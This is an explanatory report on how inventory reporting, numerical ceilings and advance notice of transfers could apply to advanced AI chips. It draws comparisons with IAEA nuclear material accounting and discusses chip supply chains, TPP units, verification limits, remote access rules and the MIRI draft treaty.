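# Inventory reporting and advance notice of transfers for advanced AI chips

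## AI chips and the three duties: reporting, ceilings and advance notice

Inventory reporting, numerical ceilings and advance notice of transfers are three duties that states use to keep track of sensitive goods. A holder reports its stock at fixed intervals, keeps it under an agreed number, and tells another party before transferring any of it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its nuclear safeguards on such duties, and several arms control treaties include them. Researchers have proposed applying the same duties to AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI systems. US export rules already require some reports.

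*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest version, a draft treaty that includes all three duties. No state has adopted it. The paper cites the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a forerunner. Parties to that treaty provided inventories of their capital ships, accepted limits on displacement, and promised notice when they replaced a vessel.

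### Who makes AI chips and who owns them

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the matrix arithmetic that current AI depends on. It multiplies large tables of numbers and sums the results, performing hundreds of trillions of operations a second. A general-purpose processor can do the same arithmetic, but far more slowly. According to *AI Chip Users*, a public dataset from the research organisation Epoch AI, developers use large numbers of AI chips for research, for training (the long computation that sets a model's internal values) and for running the finished model.

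Five companies design most AI chips. Nvidia and AMD sell data-centre processors, Google designs TPUs, Amazon designs Trainium and Inferentia chips, and Huawei designs the Ascend line. By Epoch AI's estimate, these five companies' chips account for by far the largest part of the computing power dedicated to AI worldwide. Meta and Microsoft design chips too, but in much smaller numbers.

Designing a chip and manufacturing it are separate businesses. One Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90 percent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. TSMC also dominates advanced packaging, the step that mounts the processor beside stacks of very fast memory. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds no alternative at comparable scale. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron produce that memory, and only the Dutch company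 ASML builds the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. New chips therefore pass through very few factories, where someone could count them, but millions of chips have already left and can no longer be counted there.

Packaged chips usually go next to a server assembler, a company that mounts them on boards with power, cooling and network connections. A common H100 server holds eight chips. Fast links then join servers into a cluster, which may fill one room or spread over several buildings. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* is based largely on chip vendors' revenue, which vendors book when they deliver to their immediate customer. That customer may be an assembler, and installation in a data centre can follow weeks or months later. At any moment some chips are in warehouses, workshops and lorries, so any inventory scheme has to specify who reports them.

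Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Cloud companies own virtually all the capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, so a list of owners does not reliably show who is training what.

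Nobody outside the industry has even a full list of chip owners. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, analysts working from public sources can trace about 78 percent of frontier AI chips to a named company. The rest belong to smaller firms, unidentified owners, and Chinese owners, whom Epoch AI counts as a single group. Its figure for Chinese owners also leaves out smuggled chips.

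### Measuring chips: TPP and the H100-equivalent

A plain count of chips says little about computing power, because chips differ so much in speed. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations per second as an H100, so Epoch AI treats a million of them as 2.3 million H100s. Laws and treaties need a fixed unit, and US export rules use total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

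MacTOPS means trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each one multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, so it counts as two operations, hence the factor of two. The bit length is the length of the numbers that the chip multiplies. Counted this way, a chip that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800. If it can perform 600 trillion per second on 8-bit numbers, the TPP is the same. Weighting by bit length prevents a chip from scoring higher merely for handling shorter numbers, which are easier to multiply.

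The US text, as Gomsa (2026) reproduces it, uses the highest TPP that a chip reaches at any bit length. It counts only dense arithmetic, so the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros does not raise their TPP.

Nvidia's H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which gives 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP. Scher and colleagues define that amount as one H100-equivalent. Their draft would require monitoring above the size of sixteen H100s, or 16 × 15,824 = 253,184 TPP.

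In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls on chips, set a threshold of 12,000,000 TPP for remote access to computing power, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An H100 has a TPP of 15,824, so the threshold equals about 758 H100s, or some 95 eight-chip servers. Scher and colleagues price sixteen H100s at roughly $500,000 in 2025, so 758 would cost about $24 million.

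The draft agreement uses the number 15,824 both for the TPP of one H100 and for the combined speed of sixteen H100s in trillions of operations per second (16 × 989). The meaning of "H100-equivalent" also varies between sources. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed on 8-bit numbers, or on 16-bit numbers if they cannot do 8-bit arithmetic. Its method and TPP can give different totals for the same fleet, so two governments comparing accounts would first have to agree on the formula.

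### Why governments want a count

Export controls already give governments a reason to track AI chips. Since October 2022 the United States has tightened its limits on the AI chips that companies headquartered in China can obtain, and a government that restricts shipments has an interest in knowing where the chips end up. Limits on AI training, which so far are mostly proposals, are a second reason, because the computation in a training run cannot exceed the number of chips multiplied by their speed and by the time they run. Sixteen H100s at full theoretical speed need about a week for 10²² operations and about two years for 10²⁴, a scale slightly below that of near-frontier models in 2025. A cap on chips therefore roughly caps training, but it becomes less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of capability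 falls by a factor of three each year. A third reason is to build confidence between rivals. Chips are physical objects that people can detect, count and withhold, whereas algorithms and data are easy to copy. The UN Scientific Advisory Board argues that verification based on chips could let states demonstrate compliance to each other and lower the risk of an arms race, but adds that self-reporting does not replace outside oversight.

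### What another party learns from each duty

An inventory report is a statement, made at fixed intervals, of what chips a holder has and where they are. Suppose a company reports 40,000 chips at three sites on 31 March and 46,000 on 30 June. Another party learns the size of the stock, its declared locations and its growth, but not whether 6,000 chips arrived and none left, or 16,000 arrived and 10,000 left. It also cannot rule out a fourth site. Each report may be out of date by the next morning if chips have moved.

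A ceiling is a numerical limit on stocks, production or exports. It defines a violation in advance, so the parties do not have to argue later about how much is too much. But a ceiling alone does not show what anyone holds, so outsiders cannot tell a company at a tenth of the limit from one at twice the limit.

Advance notice is a message sent before a transfer takes place, whether or not its recipient can stop the transfer. It gives the recipient time to ask questions, send an observer, or arrange to check the delivery. But notices cover only chips that move. A quarter with no notices may mean that nothing was shipped or that someone shipped chips without giving notice.

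Reports and notices are much more useful together. If the company above started with 40,000 chips, gave notice of 8,000 arriving and 2,000 leaving, and carried out those transfers, it should have 46,000 at the end of June. If its June report lists 44,000, the 2,000-chip difference needs an explanation. The same figures can be compared with the ceiling to check compliance. Nuclear accountants use this kind of balance. However, it won't reveal 5,000 chips that the company left out of its first report and never moves, because every later total will still match.

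### Licences, location tracking and monitoring of use

An export licence is one government's permission for one exporter to sell abroad. In January 2026, for example, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) opened a route for selling chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China, provided that their TPP is below 21,000 (about 1.3 H100-equivalents) and their memory bandwidth is below a second limit. The exporter must certify, among other things, that US supply is sufficient and that the buyer screens its remote users. An independent US laboratory tests a sample of the chips before export, and the bureau decides case by case. A government can attach notice and reporting duties to a licence, but the permission itself does not inform a rival state or create a running record of the buyer's chips.

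*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes two ways to check a chip's location without relying on its owner's report. Inspectors can visit a data centre, count the chips and install cameras to show that none leave. This requires physical access but little new technology. Alternatively, the chip can answer signals from servers around the world, and the delay in each reply limits how far away it can be. This method requires better protection against tampering, because anyone who extracts the secret key a chip uses to identify itself could fake its position.

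Monitoring how chips are used is a separate and harder task. A chip can be exactly where the register lists it and still be used in a forbidden training run, so a verifier has to examine the work itself. MIRI's *Summary* of the same research describes ways to do this, such as having the data centre log its computations and re-running some of them on hardware that both sides trust, or monitoring power draw and network traffic. Scher and Thiergart judge many of these methods hard to secure against a state determined to cheat.

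The gap between holding and using chips is already a practical problem for export control, because a Chinese company can rent time on chips in a third country without any chip crossing a border. Under *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a Bureau of Industry and Security rule that took effect on 19 November, exporters need a licence for advanced chips if they know that the receiving data centre will provide such customers with more than 12,000,000 TPP. (The rule uses "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of the usual "AI" because an executive order changed the wording of US documents.) *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) notes that chips a data centre installed earlier can also come under the rule if their use changes. An inventory would not show that change.

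### The MIRI draft agreement

Aaron Scher, David Abecassis, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta wrote the draft agreement of November 2025. They belong to the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit that thinks advanced AI, if built under present conditions, is likely to kill everyone on Earth. They want to postpone artificial superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, until developers can build it safely, and they expect this could take decades. The draft would cap the scale of AI training and restrict some research. Its chip provisions are meant to make compliance with the training caps possible to check.

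The United States and China would be the first two members of an Executive Council that acts only by consensus, and each could veto the decisions of a Coalition Technical Body, the expert organisation that would run the accounts. Other states would join the coalition, and the two founders could admit some of them to the council. One article sets out the three duties: a register of large chip holdings with regular updates, a limit on the computing power that anyone may keep together outside declared sites, and notice before chips move. The limit is based on the "covered chip cluster", defined as chips in one place or on a shared network that together exceed 16 H100-equivalents or a set amount of total memory. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building are at the limit, and a third would exceed it.

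Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for AI agreements and found that seven include a registry of chip locations, but only two, one of them the MIRI draft, cap chip production.

Scher and colleagues call many of the numbers in their proposed treaty guesses, expect that real governments would split its contents among several agreements, and concede that the political will to adopt it does not yet exist. They also list drawbacks, including lost benefits from AI, the surrender of the US lead and the risk that inspections leak secrets. The treaty's premise about extinction is contested, and a reader who rejects it has little reason to want the treaty as a whole. The accounting clauses depend less on that premise, because a government that wanted only to enforce export controls or watch a rival's build-up would still have to decide what to count, how often, and how long before a shipment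 to give notice.

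## How nuclear material accounting works

The IAEA set out what to count, and how often, for uranium, plutonium and thorium in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), a model text better known as INFCIRC/153. The IAEA's Board of Governors made it the basis for negotiating safeguards agreements with states that joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons. These states accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, including the United States and China, have only voluntary agreements, under which the IAEA checks selected facilities, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

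The aim of INFCIRC/153 is the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", and the IAEA has since defined both "timely" and "significant" numerically. Diversion means taking material out of peaceful use, whether for weapons or for unknown purposes. The model text doesn't limit how much plutonium a state may hold, as long as the state accounts for it. The stock limit in the 2015 Iran deal was an addition to the normal system.

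### The state's own accounts

The plant operator weighs and analyses the material and keeps the records. A national authority turns those records into reports and sends them to the IAEA, whose inspectors compare the reports with the records and then check both against the material, using their own instruments. INFCIRC/153 obliges the agency to make full use of the national system and to avoid duplicating its work. This saves a lot of work but makes the agency dependent on what states send. An IAEA guide for governments describes their declarations as the basis of verification and warns that the declarations' quality and timeliness affect how efficiently the agency can work.

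Accounting starts after mining, and the full procedures apply once uranium is pure enough to be made into fuel or enriched, which means raising its share of the fissile isotope uranium-235. The IAEA stops tracking material once a reactor has consumed it or nobody could practicably recover it. A state can also ask for exemptions for small amounts, such as up to one kilogram of plutonium in total.

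A kilogram of plutonium matters far more than a kilogram of reactor fuel, so INFCIRC/153 weights material in "effective kilograms", much as chip rules use TPP. Plutonium counts at its full weight. Uranium enriched to 1 percent or more counts at its weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so 100 kg at 5 percent is 100 × 0.05² = 0.25 effective kilograms, and 100 kg at 90 percent is 81. Several thresholds use this unit. A site that handles no more than five effective kilograms receives at most one routine inspection a year, and a state that plans to export more than one effective kilogram must notify the IAEA, normally two weeks before the material is packed.

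The state divides its nuclear industry into material balance areas. An area may be a whole reactor or one section of a factory, as long as the operator can measure everything that crosses its boundary and, when necessary, everything inside it. Small areas make it easier to tell where a loss occurred, but they require more measurements. If one step of a process is commercially secret, the state can ask for a separate area around it.

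Within each area, the operator keeps accounts by batch. A batch is a quantity of material described by one set of measurements, such as a drum of powder or a group of identical fuel assemblies. The books record plutonium in grams. For enriched uranium, they record both the total weight and the weight of the fissile isotopes, because an operator could replace enriched uranium with natural uranium without changing the total.

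### The reports and their deadlines

The first document is the initial report, which lists all nuclear material that the agreement covers, as of the last day of the month in which the agreement enters into force. The state must send it within 30 days of that date. The IAEA builds a single national inventory from this list and updates it from later reports and its own inspections.

After that, the state sends an inventory change report for each area where something has changed. The report covers imports, exports, movements between areas, plutonium produced in a reactor, uranium used up in a reactor, and measured waste. Each entry identifies the batch, the date, and the sending and receiving areas or parties for any movement. The report is due within 30 days after the end of the month in which the change occurred or the operator established it. A shipment on 1 March may therefore not appear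 in the IAEA's records until 30 April, 60 days later. The state also attaches short notes to explain the changes and give advance notice of operations, especially the date of the next stocktaking.

At that stocktaking, the operator measures or counts everything in the area. The state then sends a material balance report within 30 days, with a physical inventory listing that describes every batch separately. The balance report starts with the previous physical inventory, adds increases and subtracts decreases to reach a book figure, and corrects that figure for differences between what shippers and receivers measured. It then lists the new physical inventory and, on the last line, the difference between that and the corrected book figure. The state must file the report even if the area was empty for the whole period.

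A state must file a special report "without delay" if it may have lost more nuclear material than an agreed limit, or if the containment changes unexpectedly in a way that would let someone remove material.

Nuclear material accounting depends on a common reporting format. The IAEA's *Subsidiary Arrangements, General Part* (2017) specifies which reports contain each data field. For example, the date of a change goes in the inventory change report, while the code for the measurement point goes in both that report and the physical inventory listing. A four-character code describes the material. BQ2F, for instance, means complete assemblies of fresh oxide fuel in shipping or storage containers. Because entries are standardized, the agency can match one state's recorded export with another state's recorded import, and it sends states the results twice a year.

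### The balance equation

The figure at the bottom of the material balance report is material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening inventory + receipts and production − shipments and losses − closing inventory

Suppose a plant starts with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 120 kg and ships 100 kg. It should then have 520 kg according to its records. If the staff measure 519 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 1 kg. MUF is positive when material seems to be missing and negative when the plant seems to have gained some.

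In a plant that handles powder or liquid, MUF is almost never zero, even if everybody is honest. A reprocessing plant, for instance, dissolves spent reactor fuel in acid and separates out the plutonium. To find how much plutonium a tank holds, the operator measures the volume of liquid and the concentration of plutonium in a small sample. Each measurement has some error, and the sample may not represent the whole tank. Some plutonium also stays in pipes, filters and waste, where it is hard to measure. The errors in all four terms of the equation combine into an overall uncertainty for MUF.

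The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) lists the uncertainty the agency expects at each type of plant, based on operating experience up to the 1970s. The figure is 0.2 percent for uranium enrichment, 0.5 percent for making plutonium fuel, 1 percent for plutonium reprocessing and 25 percent for a waste store. These are standard deviations, so roughly two-thirds of results from plants that report honestly should fall within them.

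If a plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and closes its balance annually, a measurement uncertainty of 1 percent amounts to 80 kg. The IAEA cannot rule out that a bomb could be made from 8 kg of plutonium, and the uncertainty is ten times that amount. If the plant measured five times as accurately, the uncertainty would still be 16 kg, enough for two bombs by the same standard.

The IAEA usually treats a MUF as suspicious when it is two or three standard deviations from zero. With the limit at two, a MUF above 160 kg triggers an alarm for missing material at this plant. If nobody takes anything, measurement error alone will cause such an alarm in about 2.3 percent of years. If somebody removes 8 kg, one bomb's worth, the chance rises to about 2.9 percent. A thief would have to take 160 kg for the chance of an alarm to reach 50 percent. The annual balance is therefore a reasonable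 guard against the loss of a large part of the stock, but almost useless against a loss as small as 8 kg.

More frequent balances make sudden removals easier to detect. If the same plant closed its books monthly, it would process about 667 kg in each period. One percent of that is 6.7 kg, so the sudden removal of 20 kg would stand out. This assumes that the error shrinks with the amount processed and that the operator has a good estimate of what is inside the running equipment. A thief could instead take 0.7 kg every month. To catch that, an inspector adds up the monthly results, but their errors accumulate too. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty over the year is 6.7 × √12, or about 23 kg. If they come from a miscalibrated instrument that errs the same way every month, the uncertainty is back at 80 kg.

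An operator can exploit measurement uncertainty in two main ways. It can take material and record the remaining stock honestly, hoping the loss will pass as measurement error, which the IAEA's glossary calls diversion into MUF. Or it can falsify the record of what a container holds, so that the books balance and an inspector can discover the loss only by measuring the container. An operator can also inflate its waste figures to bring a suspicious MUF back to any value it wants. The agency therefore looks at trends over several years as well as single results, and its inspectors measure a random sample of containers themselves.

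### Counting sealed items

Most reactors and fuel stores are much easier to check because the material stays inside fuel assemblies, bundles of closed metal rods, and nobody opens them on site. The IAEA calls these sites item facilities, as opposed to bulk handling facilities. Inspectors count the assemblies, read their identification numbers and confirm that they are intact. MUF should be zero at an item facility. If the books list 1,000 assemblies and the pool contains 999, measurement error cannot explain the difference, so either the records are wrong or an assembly is missing.

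Inspectors still have to check that each item is genuine. An operator could replace a missing assembly with a dummy, or borrow one from another site for the day of the inspection. Inspectors use radiation detectors to identify dummies. Spent fuel under water gives off a faint blue light, so inspectors can use a viewing device above the pool to distinguish it from an object that has never been in a reactor. The agency can also inspect two sites at the same time to prevent a borrowed assembly from being counted at both.

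Even when the count of fuel assemblies is exact, the weight of plutonium in them is an estimate. Plutonium forms in the fuel while the reactor runs, and the operator calculates the quantity from operating records such as the heat produced. This estimate stays in the accounts until someone dissolves the fuel and measures the contents. The material is then accounted for in bulk rather than as individual items, with the uncertainty described above.

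INFCIRC/153 caps routine inspection of a reactor at 50 person-days a year. For a plant that handles plutonium, the annual cap is 30 times the square root of its inventory or yearly throughput, whichever is greater, measured in effective kilograms. At 8,000 kg, the cap is about 2,700 person-days, more than fifty times the cap for a reactor.

### How much, and how fast

A significant quantity is the approximate amount of material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that someone could make one nuclear explosive. It allows for processing losses, so it differs from a critical mass, which is the least material that can sustain a chain reaction. The second number, conversion time, is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal parts of a weapon. In estimating this, the IAEA assumes that the necessary workshops already exist, the state has tested its methods, and the non-nuclear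 parts are ready.

The agency developed its standard inspection criteria between 1988 and 1995, and based its goals for timely detection on those conversion times. The table shows the traditional goals beside the glossary's figures.

| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
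| Unirradiated uranium enriched to 20 percent or more | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The significant quantity determines how many items inspectors must measure to have a good chance of noticing that this amount is missing, and the detection goal determines how often they must visit. A yearly stocktaking may be enough for natural uranium in storage, but separated plutonium needs checks between stocktakings.

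The reports alone would be too slow for the most dangerous material. A report of a change early in a month may take sixty days to reach the IAEA, and by then a prepared state could have turned plutonium oxide into weapon parts. At some plants, operators therefore also submit daily figures to a secure electronic mailbox. Because they submit these figures before knowing when an inspector will arrive, inspectors can test them by visiting at short notice.

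These numbers are conventions, which makes them an obvious target for critics. The criteria are based on the assumption that any state might have the skills and workshops to convert diverted material, whatever its actual industry. Since the early 2000s the agency has moved towards plans for individual states that take account of each state's nuclear industry and record of cooperation.

### Seals and cameras

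Measuring everything again at each visit would be slow and expensive, and for spent fuel it would also be difficult. Inspectors instead try to preserve what they learned last time, which they call continuity of knowledge. They measure a container once, close it with a seal and return later to see whether anyone has opened it. If the seal is intact and the container undamaged, the earlier measurement still holds.

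A simple seal has a wire or optical fibre loop and a body with unique markings, which the agency can compare with its records. An electronic seal monitors the loop continuously and logs the time of every opening. Cameras cover places where material could move, such as the space above a fuel pool, and radiation detectors can detect fuel passing through a gate. Some of this equipment sends encrypted data to the agency, so the agency does not have to wait for an inspector to collect it.

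A broken seal is a reason to investigate, but it does not prove that anything is missing, since workers sometimes break seals by accident or in an emergency. The IAEA checks by measuring the material again. For material that is hard to remeasure, it normally applies two independent devices so that one failure doesn't destroy the record. INFCIRC/153 treats material accountancy as the measure of "fundamental importance" and seals and cameras as complements to it. Seals and cameras can show that a known container has stayed shut, but they provide no information about a container in a building where the agency has never installed them.

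### Iraq and the missing half of the declaration

Before 1991, IAEA safeguards concentrated on the material that states declared. *Safeguards Culture* (Bytchkov and Carlson, 2024) treats those years as a distinct stage. The legal scope was always wider, because INFCIRC/153 gives the IAEA the right and the obligation to apply safeguards to all nuclear material in a state's peaceful activities. But the routine procedures start from the state's own reports, and during routine inspections, inspectors could enter only agreed "strategic points" in declared facilities.

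Iraq had such an agreement from 1972. Inspectors regularly checked the research reactor fuel at its nuclear centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave IAEA teams much wider access, and they uncovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium for weapons. Iraq had hidden parts of it at undeclared sites and others at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings that routine inspectors did not enter. The IAEA could still account for the declared reactor fuel.

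Material that never enters the books does not change MUF, so the balance equation could not have exposed the programme, even with better scales or more frequent reports. For the same reason, it would miss chips left out of a company's first report.

The IAEA could also request a special inspection, which could go beyond the strategic points, if it judged a state's information inadequate. It had to consult the state first and obtain access by agreement. If the two disagreed, the Board of Governors could call on the state to act without delay. In practice, the IAEA had few grounds for a request when the accounts balanced and it had little information from other sources.

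The distinction between correctness and completeness comes from this experience. A declaration is correct if what it lists is true, and complete if it lists everything it should. Iraq's declared fuel was in its recorded location, but its declaration omitted its nuclear weapons programme. In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2 to improve its ability to check both correctness and completeness. The IAEA could carry out some of the measures under its existing powers. Others needed new legal authority, and in 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, a supplement that each state can choose to bring into force.

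The Protocol extends the declaration beyond nuclear material. A state must also describe its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, the buildings on its nuclear sites, its uranium mines, and its manufacture and export of certain specialised equipment. It sends the first declaration within 180 days and an update by 15 May each year, while export reports are due within 60 days of the end of each quarter. A secret enrichment plant needs centrifuges or other machinery, people who know how to build it and a source of uranium, so analysts can check several parts of the declarations for inconsistencies. They can also compare the declarations with trade data, satellite images and published research.

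Inspectors also gain wider physical access. On a declared nuclear site they can ask to see any building, with as little as two hours' notice if they are already there for an inspection. Elsewhere they must give at least 24 hours' notice. They can wipe surfaces and have a laboratory analyse the dust, which may show what kind of nuclear material was handled there, sometimes long after the work ended. The state can arrange the visit to protect commercial secrets or weapons-sensitive information, as long as inspectors can still resolve their question. Under the Protocol, the agency may not check every statement "mechanistically or systematically" and must have a reason for many of its visits.

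Completeness remains much harder to establish than correctness because the search for items missing from a state's declaration has no natural end. The IAEA's strongest conclusion is that all nuclear material in a state "remained in peaceful activities". It draws this conclusion after a broad evaluation finds no sign of diversion or undeclared work, and it acknowledges that absolute assurance is impossible. For other states, its conclusion covers only the declared material.

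Hiroshima for Peace's *IAEA Safeguards Applied to the NPT NNWS* reports that 131 states had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol at the end of 2020, counting Iran, which was applying the Protocol provisionally. The IAEA had reached the wider conclusion for 72 of them and was still evaluating the other 59. Another 44 states had the agreement without the Protocol. Twenty-three years after the reform, the agency could therefore vouch for all the nuclear material in 72 of 175 states. In the other 103, it could vouch only for the material their governments had declared.

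## How chips differ from fissile material for an inspector

The IAEA monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, according to the notes to Scher and colleagues' draft treaty. An agency that kept similar accounts for AI chips would have to track millions of objects, most of them new. In early 2026, Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the computing power of all AI chips sold at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI also estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025. If so, about two-thirds of it, or some 10 million H100-equivalents, reached customers that year.

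The newsletter chipbriefing, in *Weekly*, quotes a July 2026 New York Times article that gives a later Epoch AI figure of about 20 million AI chips in data centres, with the number doubling roughly every nine months. This is a count of chips, so it may not be comparable with the 15 million, which measures computing power.

Google is the largest owner, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, mainly because of the TPUs it designs for itself. Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are the other three in the top four. The 71 percent that these four and Oracle own is roughly 11 million H100-equivalents.

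All these figures are estimates from revenue, prices and press reports. Most of the ranges in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about 1.5 either side of the central value, whereas the IAEA expects a plutonium reprocessing plant to account for its plutonium to within about 1 percent. The margin for chips is wide mainly because manufacturers know how many they have sold but do not consistently publish the number. Epoch AI is most confident in its Nvidia figures, because Nvidia has disclosed some shipments, and least confident in its Amazon figures. If governments required every chip designer to report unit sales, much of the uncertainty would disappear before any inspection.

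### Easy to count, hard to notice

Chips are separate objects, and each can carry a serial number. Accounting for a hall of chips is therefore more like accounting for a pool of fuel assemblies, where material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero, than like accounting for plutonium solution in a plant.

Inspectors would still have to check that each object matches its label. Someone could remove a working H100 and leave its casing and serial number in the rack with a dead processor inside. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) therefore includes the integrity of chips, as well as their number and location, among the things to verify. In a large data centre, inspectors would test only a sample of the chips, which reintroduces some uncertainty. If 1 percent of the chips are dummies, an inspector who tests 300 at random has about a 95 percent chance of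 finding at least one. If 0.1 percent are dummies, the chance falls to 26 percent.

Chips are much harder to detect at a distance than fissile material. Plutonium emits radiation, and uranium centrifuges release distinctive particles that inspectors can collect some way from the plant. Baker finds no obvious equivalent for AI. A chip in a crate looks like other electronics, so a customs officer has to trust the shipping papers or open the crate and recognise the contents. Shielded highly enriched uranium is also difficult to detect at a border. Dust in an empty laboratory can reveal nuclear work years later, but chips leave no trace in a server rack after they are removed.

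Chips become easy to notice only when many run together, because together they use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists infrared images, power records and customs data among the possible signs of a secret data centre. It also lists ways to avoid detection, such as building underground or releasing the heat into a large body of water.

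Larger sites are more conspicuous. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI had about 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre capacity at the end of 2025 and computing power equal to 1.74 million H100s. That is 1.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. At the same efficiency, a hidden site with 100,000 H100-equivalents would draw about 110 megawatts, as much as nearly 90,000 average American homes. Sixteen H100-equivalents would draw about 17 kilowatts, as much as fourteen homes, and could sit in an ordinary office building without attracting attention.

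### Short lives and rising speed

Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a stock hidden in 1990 is still dangerous. A data-centre chip probably lasts three to six years, according to Epoch AI. This helps inspectors, because mistakes in the first inventory matter less over time. Suppose a company conceals chips that provide 1 percent of the world's computing power. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. After three years at that rate, the hidden chips would provide less than 0.03 percent of the total, and some would have failed.

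That comfort depends on growth. If a treaty stopped production, a hidden 1 percent would remain about 1 percent until the chips wore out.

Because chips have short service lives, inspectors would also have to verify their retirement, a task that hardly exists for plutonium. If a steady stock of 15 million H100-equivalents lasted three to six years, between 2.5 and 5 million would leave service each year. An owner could report a working chip as scrap and keep it, much as a nuclear operator can inflate its waste figures. Epoch AI makes no explicit deduction for retired chips because they make little difference to the total while sales grow so fast, but an inspectorate could not leave them out. Under the MIRI draft, every broken chip would count as working until officials had certified its destruction.

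Plutonium does not improve with each generation, but chips do. An inspector therefore needs to know which model is in the rack, and any rule of thumb for estimating capacity soon goes out of date. OpenAI's growth is a good example. At the end of 2023 it had about 0.2 gigawatts and 103,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.9 kilowatts for each. Two years later the figure was 1.1 kilowatts. An inspector who applied the 2023 ratio to the 2025 power figure would have estimated OpenAI's fleet at just under a million H100-equivalents, when Epoch AI's estimate is 1.74 million. (Epoch AI does the conversion itself from the mix of chips that Nvidia sold in each period, so this is an illustration rather than an independent measurement.)

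Recording chips in weighted units such as TPP accounts for differences in speed, as long as the declared model is the true one. But newer chips still pack more capacity into each unit. By Epoch AI's measure, seven of Google's TPUv7 chips are about as fast as sixteen H100s. For the same capacity, an inspector has fewer chips to count, but a smuggler also has fewer to carry, and a single missing chip matters more than it did a generation earlier.

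### Mass products from very few factories

Private companies own most AI chips and use them for ordinary business. Inspectors already deal with private firms, which run many nuclear power plants, and Baker counts corporate regulation among the similarities between the two fields. Chips are harder to inspect because of their number, the variety of their owners and their distribution between countries. Even Epoch AI's count leaves out gaming processors, which can also do AI work.

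The burden would also fall on different countries than it does under nuclear safeguards. Five US companies own most of the stock of advanced AI chips, so a serious system would have to begin in the United States, which accepts nuclear safeguards only voluntarily.

Baker's rough calculations suggest that inspections would cost about the same as nuclear safeguards or less, counting both the inspectors' budget and the disruption to business. The estimate assumes that the rules cover only large-scale AI development in data centres and that nobody can get around them with consumer chips, so it does not apply to a system that has to track every gaming processor.

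Chips are clearly easier to control than fissile material at the production stage. Uranium mines, processing equipment and nuclear facilities are spread over many countries, whereas leading AI chips pass through the few factories described at the start. Rapid growth makes this concentration more useful. If capacity continues to grow 3.3-fold a year, an agency that starts recording chips as they leave the factory will have recorded about 70 percent of world capacity after one year and 91 percent after two, even if it never finds any older chips.

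The same calculation is much less favourable under a production freeze, because new chips would no longer outnumber the old ones and the agency would have to find the existing stock. Counting at the factory is therefore better suited to enforcing export controls in a growing market than to a treaty that aims to stop the growth.

Most of the leading chip factories are in Taiwan, which is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips. They also warn that the supply chain may become less concentrated the longer governments wait.

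### Work that leaves no trace in the inventory

An AI developer can use chips on another continent, whereas a bomb-maker must have the plutonium on hand. Inventory figures for chips don't change when a new user logs in. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used about 1.74 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic about 1.19 million, nearly all of them rented.

Remote use separates possession of chips from control of them, whereas nuclear accounts can usually treat the two together. When a batch of uranium changes hands, it leaves one material balance area and enters another. When a cloud company assigns 50,000 chips to a new customer, their owner and location stay the same, and another customer may be using them by the following week. An inventory could include the user's name, but that entry would go out of date far sooner than the rest. The US remote-access rule addresses part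 of this problem by attaching conditions to the original export.

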